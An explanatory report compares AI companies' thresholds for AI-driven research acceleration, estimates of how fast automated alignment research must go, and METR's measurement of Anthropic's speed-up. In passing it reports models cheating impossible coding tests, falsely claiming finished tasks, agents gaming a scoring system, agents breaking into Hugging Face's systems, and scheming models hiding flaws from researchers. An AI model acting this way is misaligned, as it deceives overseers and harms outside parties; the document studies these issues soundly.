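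For science as a whole, OpenAI has talked of fitting 25 years of progress into five. That is an average speed-up of five times, half of Amodei's tenfold, and experiments and clinical trials limit both in the same way. If the pace rose steadily from today's level, it would have to reach nine times that level by the end of the fifth year to average five.

### Anthropic's line at twice the pace

A threshold needs a more exact definition than a goal, because crossing it is supposed to make the company act. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times, which shows how hard it is to define one.

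Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research capability to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective training compute, which counts both extra chips and better algorithms.

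The lower level is close to the goal OpenAI later set itself, since both describe an AI doing junior research work. Anthropic treated that ability as a reason for more safeguards. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the level, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced both levels with a single threshold for automated research. One test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of improvement. That is a much higher bar, because on Cotra's weights doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about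 1.2 times as fast.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress meets two conditions.

The first condition is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI. It compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The second condition is that automated research plausibly accounts for a large part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further if it continues.

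Anthropic added an example to the changelog to explain why it compares the pace of progress with the past as well as with a world without AI. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index and would now improve by only 5 without AI, because chips had become scarce. If AI keeps the rate at 10, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of rapid recursive self-improvement. If models instead improved by 20 points a year only because the company had bought far more chips, they wouldn't meet the second condition, the comparison with a world without AI.

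These tests require a large speed-up but are lenient about the evidence for it. Anthropic can cross its threshold by expecting a doubling before one has happened, and AI's role in it only has to be plausible. Both conditions leave room for judgement, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is partly why people who accept METR's estimate can still disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

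### OpenAI's line at five times the pace

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, called High and Critical.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The threshold describes added labour, and if the assistants doubled the research labour available, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast using Cotra's weights. The research intern that OpenAI has announced as a goal sounds like a weaker version of this assistant, so meeting that goal doesn't by itself show that the company has reached High.

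OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The leading indicator, or early sign, is an AI agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator, which appears after the change has begun, is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". This pace has to last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

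If "several months" means three to six, AI would make the equivalent of 15 to 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the speed-up had lasted long enough to meet the lagging indicator. That is three to six new generations of models, at four weeks each.

The leading indicator, a superhuman researcher, might not give OpenAI much earlier warning. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the progress multiplier reaches 9 only about two months before that researcher arrives. If algorithms supply half of progress, a multiplier of 9 is equivalent to a fivefold overall pace. By the time that pace had lasted several months, the superhuman researcher would also have arrived, and OpenAI would have almost no time to prepare between the two indicators.

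A critique from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects to the Critical level on similar grounds. Its original version, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, dismisses the leading indicator because it applies only once AI is already better than the best human researchers. The critique also points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, "several months", or how to judge when two improvements are equivalent. These are fair complaints, since a company could avoid the line by calling a large improvement half a generation.

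The critique suggests that development should halt when an AI reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take people two months, as measured by an independent body. This would remove the need to agree on a generation or a baseline year. But building a set of two-month tasks and timing people on them would be slow and expensive. The length of task an AI can complete is also only an indirect measure of how fast research is going.

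### Google DeepMind's line without a number

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has thresholds for AI research, but those in its third version, from September 2025, don't specify a speedup multiple. One is reached when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the other when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The second is similar to Anthropic's test of replacing its research staff but covers one team at a time.

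Google's threshold has no number, so the company doesn't have to defend a figure like two or five, but the threshold is harder for outsiders to check. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling at Google would be "substantial".

### The same lines in common units

The formulas for overall progress, the progress multiplier and the labour uplift make these numbers easier to compare. The table assumes that algorithms supply half of progress, that labour and experiment compute have equal weight, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. The middle row shows a threefold speed-up that forecasters considered in 2025.

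| Line | Overall speed-up | Progress multiplier | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Forecasting question from 2025 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| OpenAI's Critical level | 5 | 9 | 81 |

OpenAI's threshold speed-up is 2.5 times as large as Anthropic's, but it requires nine times the labour uplift. The gap is smaller if labour matters more. With a labour weight of two-thirds, the required uplifts are about 5 for Anthropic's threshold and 27 for OpenAI's. All these uplifts would have to keep growing to maintain the pace as ideas get harder to find.

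The baselines also differ. OpenAI's is a single year, 2024, so an unusually slow or fast year would lower or raise its threshold. Anthropic's is its best sustained stretch. If that stretch was 40% faster than 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be 2.8 times the 2024 pace, and the difference between the two companies' thresholds would shrink to less than a factor of two.

Neither policy explains its choice of number. OpenAI says it is concerned that at a high enough speed its current oversight would fail to identify new risks in time. That is a reason to have a threshold, but it would support a threshold of three times the pace just as well as one of five times.

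Anthropic's reporting schedule is one way to judge how much faster AI progress could get before oversight falls behind. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If progress were twice as fast, models would improve as much between reports as they once did in six to twelve months, and if it were five times as fast, as much as they once did in 15 to 30 months. Outside reviewers get 30 days to comment, in which models would improve as much as they once did in two months or five months, respectively.

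### What a company must do at its line

Anthropic's threshold leads mainly to more safety work, reporting and outside review. The company plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all important activity in its AI development and analyse the logs for problems, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It also wants its staff to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. Many of these plans come from its safety roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public but "not hard commitments".

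Outside review is a firmer requirement. If a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of a risk report, at least one independent reviewer must see the full report, except for legally restricted material, and publish an assessment.

Anthropic has promised to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

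A close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards fits neither situation. If two companies were both improving their models at twice the old pace and neither could show that its systems were safe, the policy wouldn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases these promises don't cover.

Anthropic's previous policy had a simpler rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it also means that the threshold is least likely to slow Anthropic when competition is strongest.

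OpenAI's duty is much stricter on paper. At the Critical threshold, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. The critique from May 2026 calls this a built-in escape hatch, because OpenAI can lift the halt on its own judgement. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a specification alone shouldn't be enough.

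OpenAI hasn't announced that it has crossed this line. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". But the automated researcher it is working towards for 2028 could bring it close. That system would work under human supervision, unlike fully automated research, but if it outperformed human scientists it would meet the leading indicator, which could oblige OpenAI to stop.

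OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, another area where the framework has the same rule about halting development. OpenAI suspected this in early August 2026 and confirmed it on 1 September. In between, it moved work on Astra into more secure research environments, and according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it paused many related projects until they met a tougher standard. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

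These restrictions mostly shifted OpenAI's work to other models rather than reducing it. In the week after the August restrictions, computing power for Astra-class models in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Other models received 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that computing power placed under new controls will naturally flow into other research.

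Halting only the model that crossed the threshold may be acceptable for cybersecurity, since the danger comes mostly from one model's abilities. But when the threshold is for the speed of research, the danger comes from the company's whole research effort. If OpenAI paused its best automated researcher and gave the chips to its second-best, progress might slow only a little. An effective halt would have to cover much more than that one model.

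### From speed to capability

OpenAI may not keep its fivefold threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Three months later, it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Free Press Journal notes that much of the framework dates back to 2023.

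In late November OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before building systems beyond an agreed level of capability. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested judging capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

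If developers limited capability rather than speed, they wouldn't need to agree on a baseline year, work out how much of an acceleration AI caused, or wait several months to see if it lasts. They would still need to know how fast they were approaching the limit, because that determines how long they have to improve their monitoring. The proposal depends on other companies accepting it, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing work in September as a reason for common rules.

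### How likely forecasters thought such a jump

In its 2025 study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and AI experts how likely the rate of AI progress was to triple by 2029. That speed-up would fall between Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's. The median superforecaster gave 8% and the median AI expert gave 20%.

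These answers suggest higher odds for a doubling and even lower odds for OpenAI's fivefold pace, since progress would have to reach triple speed first. They don't show how much higher or lower, and the baselines differ, so they don't directly give the probability that either company will reach its threshold.

The forecasters were much more doubtful than Kokotajlo and Lifland in the same year. In the *Takeoff Forecast*, which starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027, that coder has a progress multiplier of 5, which would triple overall progress if algorithms supply half of it. The forecasters took part in a small pilot study, so a few different participants could have moved the medians noticeably. The study also took place before METR's work at Anthropic, which gave a range for the speed-up that goes as high as three.

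## How much faster safety essays need alignment research to go

None of the developers' thresholds sets a pace for alignment research, although several companies plan to have AI do much of it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is a plan for catching and correcting misaligned behaviour in the first AI systems with human-expert ability. Those systems would then automate a large part of safety research, but the plan gives no estimate of the speedup.

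The few explicit figures come from posts and comments on online forums where people who work on AI safety argue. The posters offered them as quick guesses, not based on any survey or measurement, but they still show how large a speed-up people have in mind when they hope that AI will solve alignment in time.

### How much work might be left

One forum contributor listed ways in which relying on AI of roughly human ability could go wrong. One was that avoiding a catastrophe from AI one step smarter than humans might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. The contributor was still somewhat optimistic, as long as developers could delay for one to three years at a critical point.

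Three hundred people working for 500 years do 150,000 researcher-years of work. The same 300 people would have to work 500 times as fast to finish it in one year, 250 times as fast to finish in two, and about 167 times as fast to finish in three. A fourfold speed-up lasting two years would get them through eight of the 500 years of work, leaving 492.

Another contributor tried to estimate the size of the problem by comparing it with past engineering. Making steam engines reasonably safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than three million. AI safety research had taken between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle value near 10,000. Most of these estimates came from language models, and they differed from one model to another. The contributor then guessed that alignment was 10–20% finished, which would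 leave 40,000 to 90,000 researcher-years of work if 10,000 had been done so far.

A much larger figure comes from a discussion about handing all safety work over to AI. One participant guessed that 100,000 AI systems good enough to take over the work, each doing 20 years of research, would probably find a way to align far more capable systems. That is two million researcher-years. The participant had earlier mentioned a million AI systems working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much, and when someone pointed out the difference, replied that it was within the margin of error.

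| Guess | Researcher-years left | Speed-up for 300 people to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 researchers for 500 years | 150,000 | 250 |
| Alignment is 10–20% done | 40,000 to 90,000 | 67 to 150 |
| 100,000 AI systems for 20 years | 2,000,000 | 3,300 |

All of these far exceed any speed-up people expect from AI that merely assists them. The plans only make sense if AI systems eventually do the research themselves, in very large numbers or at very high speed.

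### How fast the work might go

The participant who proposed 100,000 AI systems also guessed how much people could do before handing safety work over to AI. In the example, AI that makes researchers' labour three times as fast arrives in late 2028, three years after the comment. An AI better than any human coder arrives in late 2029, and AI good enough to take over all safety work arrives in late 2030. Safety research goes 2.5 times as fast on average in the year before the superhuman coder arrives and four times as fast in the year after.

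Three calendar years at the ordinary pace, plus two that produce 6.5 years' worth of research, make 9.5 years of research in five calendar years, an average speed-up of 1.9 times. The *AI 2027* multipliers for a similar stage range from 5 to 25.

The same plan can include a fourfold speed-up and a need for two million researcher-years because the two figures apply to different stages. Before the handover, people only have to make one generation of AI trustworthy enough to continue the work. Afterwards, the AI systems have to keep each new generation safe while the company carries on improving its models.

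For this later stage, the participant assumed that the AI systems would think about 40 times as fast as people, so 20 years of research would take six months. That seemed too slow, because the participant saw about a 65% chance that capabilities would move far ahead in that time. But the AI systems would improve along the way. If the next two generations worked as though they were three and ten times as fast as the first, the participant reckoned, 20 years of work would take about 0.05 years, or less than three weeks. A simple average of the three speeds gives between five and six weeks. The participant put the chance of alignment keeping up at perhaps 80%, and called the modelling badly oversimplified.

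In 2023 a writer who worked at Open Philanthropy worried that AI would probably become useful for alignment research at about the same time as for capabilities research. Superintelligence could therefore be years or only months away by the time AI makes alignment research more than three times as fast. At three times the ordinary pace, researchers would do six years of work in two years, but only nine months of work in three months.

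The writer's answer was for a cautious group of developers, several months ahead of everyone else, to stop improving its models when further progress would be dangerous and put all of its computing power into alignment research. By the writer's calculation, each month of lead would then be worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. The calculation treats 100 tokens of AI output (a token is a short piece of text) as equal to one second of a researcher's time, a number the writer admitted to more or less making up.

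At that rate, the group could do 150,000 researcher-years of work in eight months. But each of the 15,000 AI researchers would have worked for only ten years, whereas the original guess had 300 people working for 500 years. Whether the two are equivalent depends on how well large numbers of researchers can divide up the work.

### The minimum viable product

The idea that people need to align only an AI researcher, and can leave the rest to it, goes back to Leike. In 2022, a year before OpenAI launched its Superalignment team, he called such a system an "alignment MVP", short for minimum viable product, a business term for the simplest version of something that is good enough to use. Leike argued that it doesn't have to be safe in every situation, because it can do research without access to the open internet or the power to act in the outside world.

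His main premise is that people can recognise good alignment research more easily than they can produce it. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. He also pointed out that if people couldn't tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, they would have the same problem with proposals from other people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out the case for this plan in a 2025 essay. He defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He then compares a route to safe superintelligence in which people do all the research themselves with one in which they first build an alignment MVP and do the rest with its help.

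A safe superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so the MVP approach can work whenever the human-only approach can. It may also work when the human-only approach can't, because people might be able to align an expert-level AI but not something far smarter.

This is a good argument for preferring the MVP route, but it doesn't show how fast the route is. Carlsmith expects AI researchers to be much faster than people but gives no multiplier. He also lists many ways the route could fail. An alignment MVP might arrive too late, or the company might give it too little computing power. The AI might secretly work against its developers, which researchers call scheming. There may be too few good examples of alignment research to train on, or too few people willing to do the tedious work of making AI good at it. He writes most about the problem that people may be unable to tell whether the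 AI's research is any good.

### Why checking may limit the speed

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In some fields, people can tell from a single number whether the work succeeded, such as how well a model predicts the next word. In ordinary science, people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretation with another experiment. In fields such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it.

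Carlsmith sees much alignment research as empirical work that resembles ordinary science. Researchers train a model to deceive, for example, and then test whether their methods detect it. He is fairly optimistic about automating this work, since people have a good record of judging science. Conceptual alignment research is harder to automate. It includes identifying threats that don't exist yet, planning an overall strategy, and arguing from scattered evidence that a system is safe. People who do this work disagree for years about what counts as progress.

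Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking AI, such as having two models argue in front of a human judge or inspecting a model's internal workings. Better checking would make it safer to automate conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, but assumes that a safe superintelligence will need more such advances.

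If conceptual work takes up a fifth of researchers' time and AI speeds up only the rest, alignment research can go at most five times as fast.

Human review can also limit the speedup. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a reviewer would have to get through a year's worth of work in about one working day for research to go 250 times as fast. Carlsmith notes that review doesn't have to hold up the research, because the AI could carry on while people check its work and intervene only when they find a problem. But a mistake could then affect everything the AI has done since.

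He also sees a gap in Leike's comparison with human proposals. When people judge a colleague's work, they usually know that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to please them. They know much less about an AI's motives, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the checking problem is serious even if no AI is scheming. They focus on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is reliably wrong. A developer who trains AI on human approval of such work will get research that convinces people, including research with mistakes that people tend to miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them.

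Current models give some reason to worry. On coding tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, its Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. People can catch most of these errors today by running the code, but a flaw in an argument that a model is safe is less obvious.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 20%. Research by copies of one model is likely to share assumptions, so a thousand AI-written studies may provide much less evidence than a thousand studies by different people. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a developer could end up confident and wrong. Faster research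 would then have produced more papers without making the next model safer.

### Anthropic's test on ten alignment failures

Anthropic has tested automated researchers on empirical alignment work, where results are easiest to check. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment researchers as much as they speed up the development of new models. In that study, Anthropic had Claude look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

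A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems that other researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), giving in to harmful requests, and inventing facts. For each problem, they picked a small open model to fix and three to five benchmarks to score it on.

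Four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

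A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero if its result on even one of them didn't improve. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

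Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On almost every problem, they also reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that tests models in long simulated conversations.

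For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human proposal. The lead over the best human proposal was much smaller, at about 20%.

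This comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, which is how the agents spent most of their time. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the people they hired.

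Cost is easier to compare than speed. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $128, not counting the chips used to train the models. A human researcher who used all eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

The study doesn't measure how much faster alignment research went, and an estimate depends on what the agents replaced. If a human researcher could try one method a day, 150 methods would take 30 weeks, so finishing in two days would be about a hundredfold speed-up, but only for this kind of work. If searching for training methods with a clear score made up a fifth of alignment research and AI did it instantly, the whole field would go 1.25 times as fast. OpenAI's reported rise in safety workweeks doesn't show how much faster research went either, because workweeks measure effort, not progress toward a solution.

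Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. That model then scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning method used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That number compares amounts of training data, not research speed. The 65% is also less impressive than the same score on an unseen test would be, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of test used to score its result.

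Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, it tried to disguise training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined AI researcher could tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

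### Whether researchers add up

Every conversion into researcher-years assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that this doesn't hold for alignment research, because someone with an original idea of how to solve the problem usually starts a new line of work instead of speeding up an existing one.

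Suppose, as a toy model, that each line of work on a problem takes 30 years because every step depends on the one before. Ten researchers on ten lines have ten chances to succeed, but the first success still comes after 30 years. If assistants doubled one researcher's speed, the first success would come after 15. In this model, the 15,000 AI researchers who each do ten years of work during an eight-month pause would all be only a third of the way through when it ended.

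One reply is that AI researchers also think faster. At 15 times human speed, the figure used in the 2023 calculation, a 30-year line of work takes two years. At 40 times, it takes nine months. This reply is strong for work that consists of thinking but much weaker for work that includes slow experiments. If a tenth of the 30 years is spent on experiments that AI can't shorten, the work still takes at least three years.

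Copies of one model could also agree on a direction more easily than people with rival theories. Chen and colleagues found weak evidence that agents can build on each other's work. When they removed the forum where the five agents shared results, the agents closed 17.1% of the sycophancy gap instead of 23.3%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

But the agents also tended to converge too much on the same methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on the same published technique, and on power-seeking 95% relied on another. Such agreement is useful for improving a known method, but if nobody has found the right method yet, a hundred thousand copies that all pursue the most popular one don't help much. Chen and colleagues could push agents towards more original ideas by rejecting familiar ones. In a later test, one of the resulting methods did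 much better than the usual approach and the other did worse.

Soares's argument is most convincing for conceptual research, where each new researcher may have a different picture of the whole problem, and least convincing for problems like the ten in Anthropic's study, which different agents can work on separately. The 500-year guess leaves open which kind of work would fill those years. If it were mostly conceptual, 300 people working for 500 years could accomplish far more than 15,000 AI researchers working for ten.

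### Whether alignment would keep pace with capabilities

If AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research, as people often reply to worries about time, this only keeps the present balance between them, because the early window shrinks as capabilities research speeds up. If the window would last two years at today's pace, fitting 500 years of alignment work into it would require speeding up alignment research 250 times as much as capabilities research.

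Equal speed-ups also require AI to be as good at alignment research as at capabilities research, and people to be able to check both equally well. Experiments in the two fields would have to take about the same time, and their problems would have to get harder at the same rate. Companies would have to keep giving alignment at least its present share of resources.

Alignment and capabilities research require many of the same skills. Both involve writing code, training models and interpreting results, and Anthropic's agents did all three. But AI has more examples of capabilities research to learn from, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to make AI good at it. Carlsmith hopes that companies will solve similar problems when they automate biology and physics, and that alignment will benefit. He also warns that this could come too late, after AI research has sped up.

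Progress in alignment is harder to check than progress in capabilities. A developer can train a model, run a benchmark and learn within days whether its capabilities improved. Nobody can safely test whether a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as how honest a model is in simulations. Bowkis and colleagues add that later experiments often correct mistakes in ordinary science, whereas a mistaken judgement that a system is safe might cause harm before anyone corrects it.

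The difference is smaller than it looks, because capabilities research also involves judgements that are hard to check, such as which project will matter in two years. Models already cheat on coding tasks that capabilities researchers care about, which slows that research too. One forum participant expected the difference to be small by the time AI could take over safety work. Others replied that a scheming model would hide what alignment researchers were looking for but wouldn't resist capabilities research in the same way.

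The need to run experiments could slow either alignment or capabilities research more. Training new models takes huge amounts of computing power, so a shortage of chips might hold back capabilities research more. In the formula that Cotra used, a tenfold labour uplift makes research 3.2 times as fast if labour has a weight of a half, and 4.6 times as fast if it has a weight of two-thirds. If the weight were a half for capabilities research and two-thirds for alignment research, alignment's speed-up would be about 1.5 times as large.

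Such a speedup is plausible for the problems in Anthropic's study, since each attempt took half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when AI works on its own for days, and rare ones may show up only after many such runs. They conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. That is a judgement about future models, but slower tests do mean fewer attempts. A researcher who needs a week to see whether a method worked can try about 50 a year, while each of Anthropic's agents tried about 30 in two days.

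Companies have the most control over how they divide their resources. One forum contributor assumed that a company would spend 5% of its resources on preventing AI from taking over and most of the rest on improving its models. Another argued that a company with human-level AI would use it the way it uses its human staff now, with a small minority on safety, because competitors would still be close behind.

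If progress rose in proportion to resources, a company that raised alignment's share of its research resources from 5% to 50% would make alignment research ten times as fast and capabilities research about half as fast. Relative to capabilities, alignment would move 19 times as fast as before, even if the AI itself did not improve. Leike has argued that automation makes this shift easier, because a company can quickly reassign chips from one kind of research to the other. The company would have to be willing to fall behind, though, and large teams might use the extra resources less efficiently than the calculation assumes.

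Finally, alignment may get harder as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable systems can misbehave in more ways and produce work that is harder to evaluate. Participants in the forum discussion thought the difficulty of alignment was probably linked to that of capabilities research, since both would go more slowly if small experiments taught researchers little. But the link is only partial. If each generation of models took as much capabilities research as the last but needed 50% more alignment work, the fifth generation after today's would need about 7.6 times as much alignment work as today's. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would then leave alignment further behind with each model.

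## Measurements of acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Whether alignment research can keep up with capabilities depends partly on how fast capabilities research is already moving. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence of that speed came from the companies doing the research. On 5 November METR published its assessment of Anthropic, based on the company's internal records, and two weeks later OpenAI released new figures of its own.

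### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, or a little over half a year of one person's work in total. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

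According to Zvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and its own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on an agreed range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

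Before seeing Anthropic's internal evidence, METR would have been surprised by a large acceleration, because progress depends heavily on chips and ideas get harder to find. To speed up much, a company would need remarkable growth in some other input. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After seeing the evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the team disagreed, and METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

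That conclusion is the team's judgement from everything it saw, while the 1.9 usually quoted beside it is a statistical estimate from benchmark scores alone. The two figures are close but have different weaknesses.

### How benchmark scores become a rate

The 1.9 comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests, some of them too easy for new models and others too hard for old ones. Epoch borrows a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. The expected score is

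1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives every model an ability on the same scale, even if two models have no test in common.

METR then estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if the scores had been rising by 10 points a year, they would have risen by 19 points in the year since.

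That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The assumed shape of the curve strongly affects estimates of how much a model has improved. Under the formula above, a model that improves from 95% to 98% on a test has gained 2.3 times as much ability as one that improves from 50% to 60%. If the curve has the shape of a normal distribution instead, it has gained only 1.6 times as much. The newest models score near the top of many tests, where there are few data points to determine the curve's shape, so estimates of their recent gains depend on this assumption.

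The index also covers only tasks with checkable answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the finding significant but thinks it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work.

### The models nobody outside can use

METR's estimate includes three recent models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could place them on a timeline with the public models using the date most Anthropic employees got access to each.

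These models matter a lot because the faster period was only a year old, so a public record running three months behind would miss a quarter of it. They also help show whether Anthropic's progress sped up. Judging by released models alone, Zvi writes, someone could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at their old pace.

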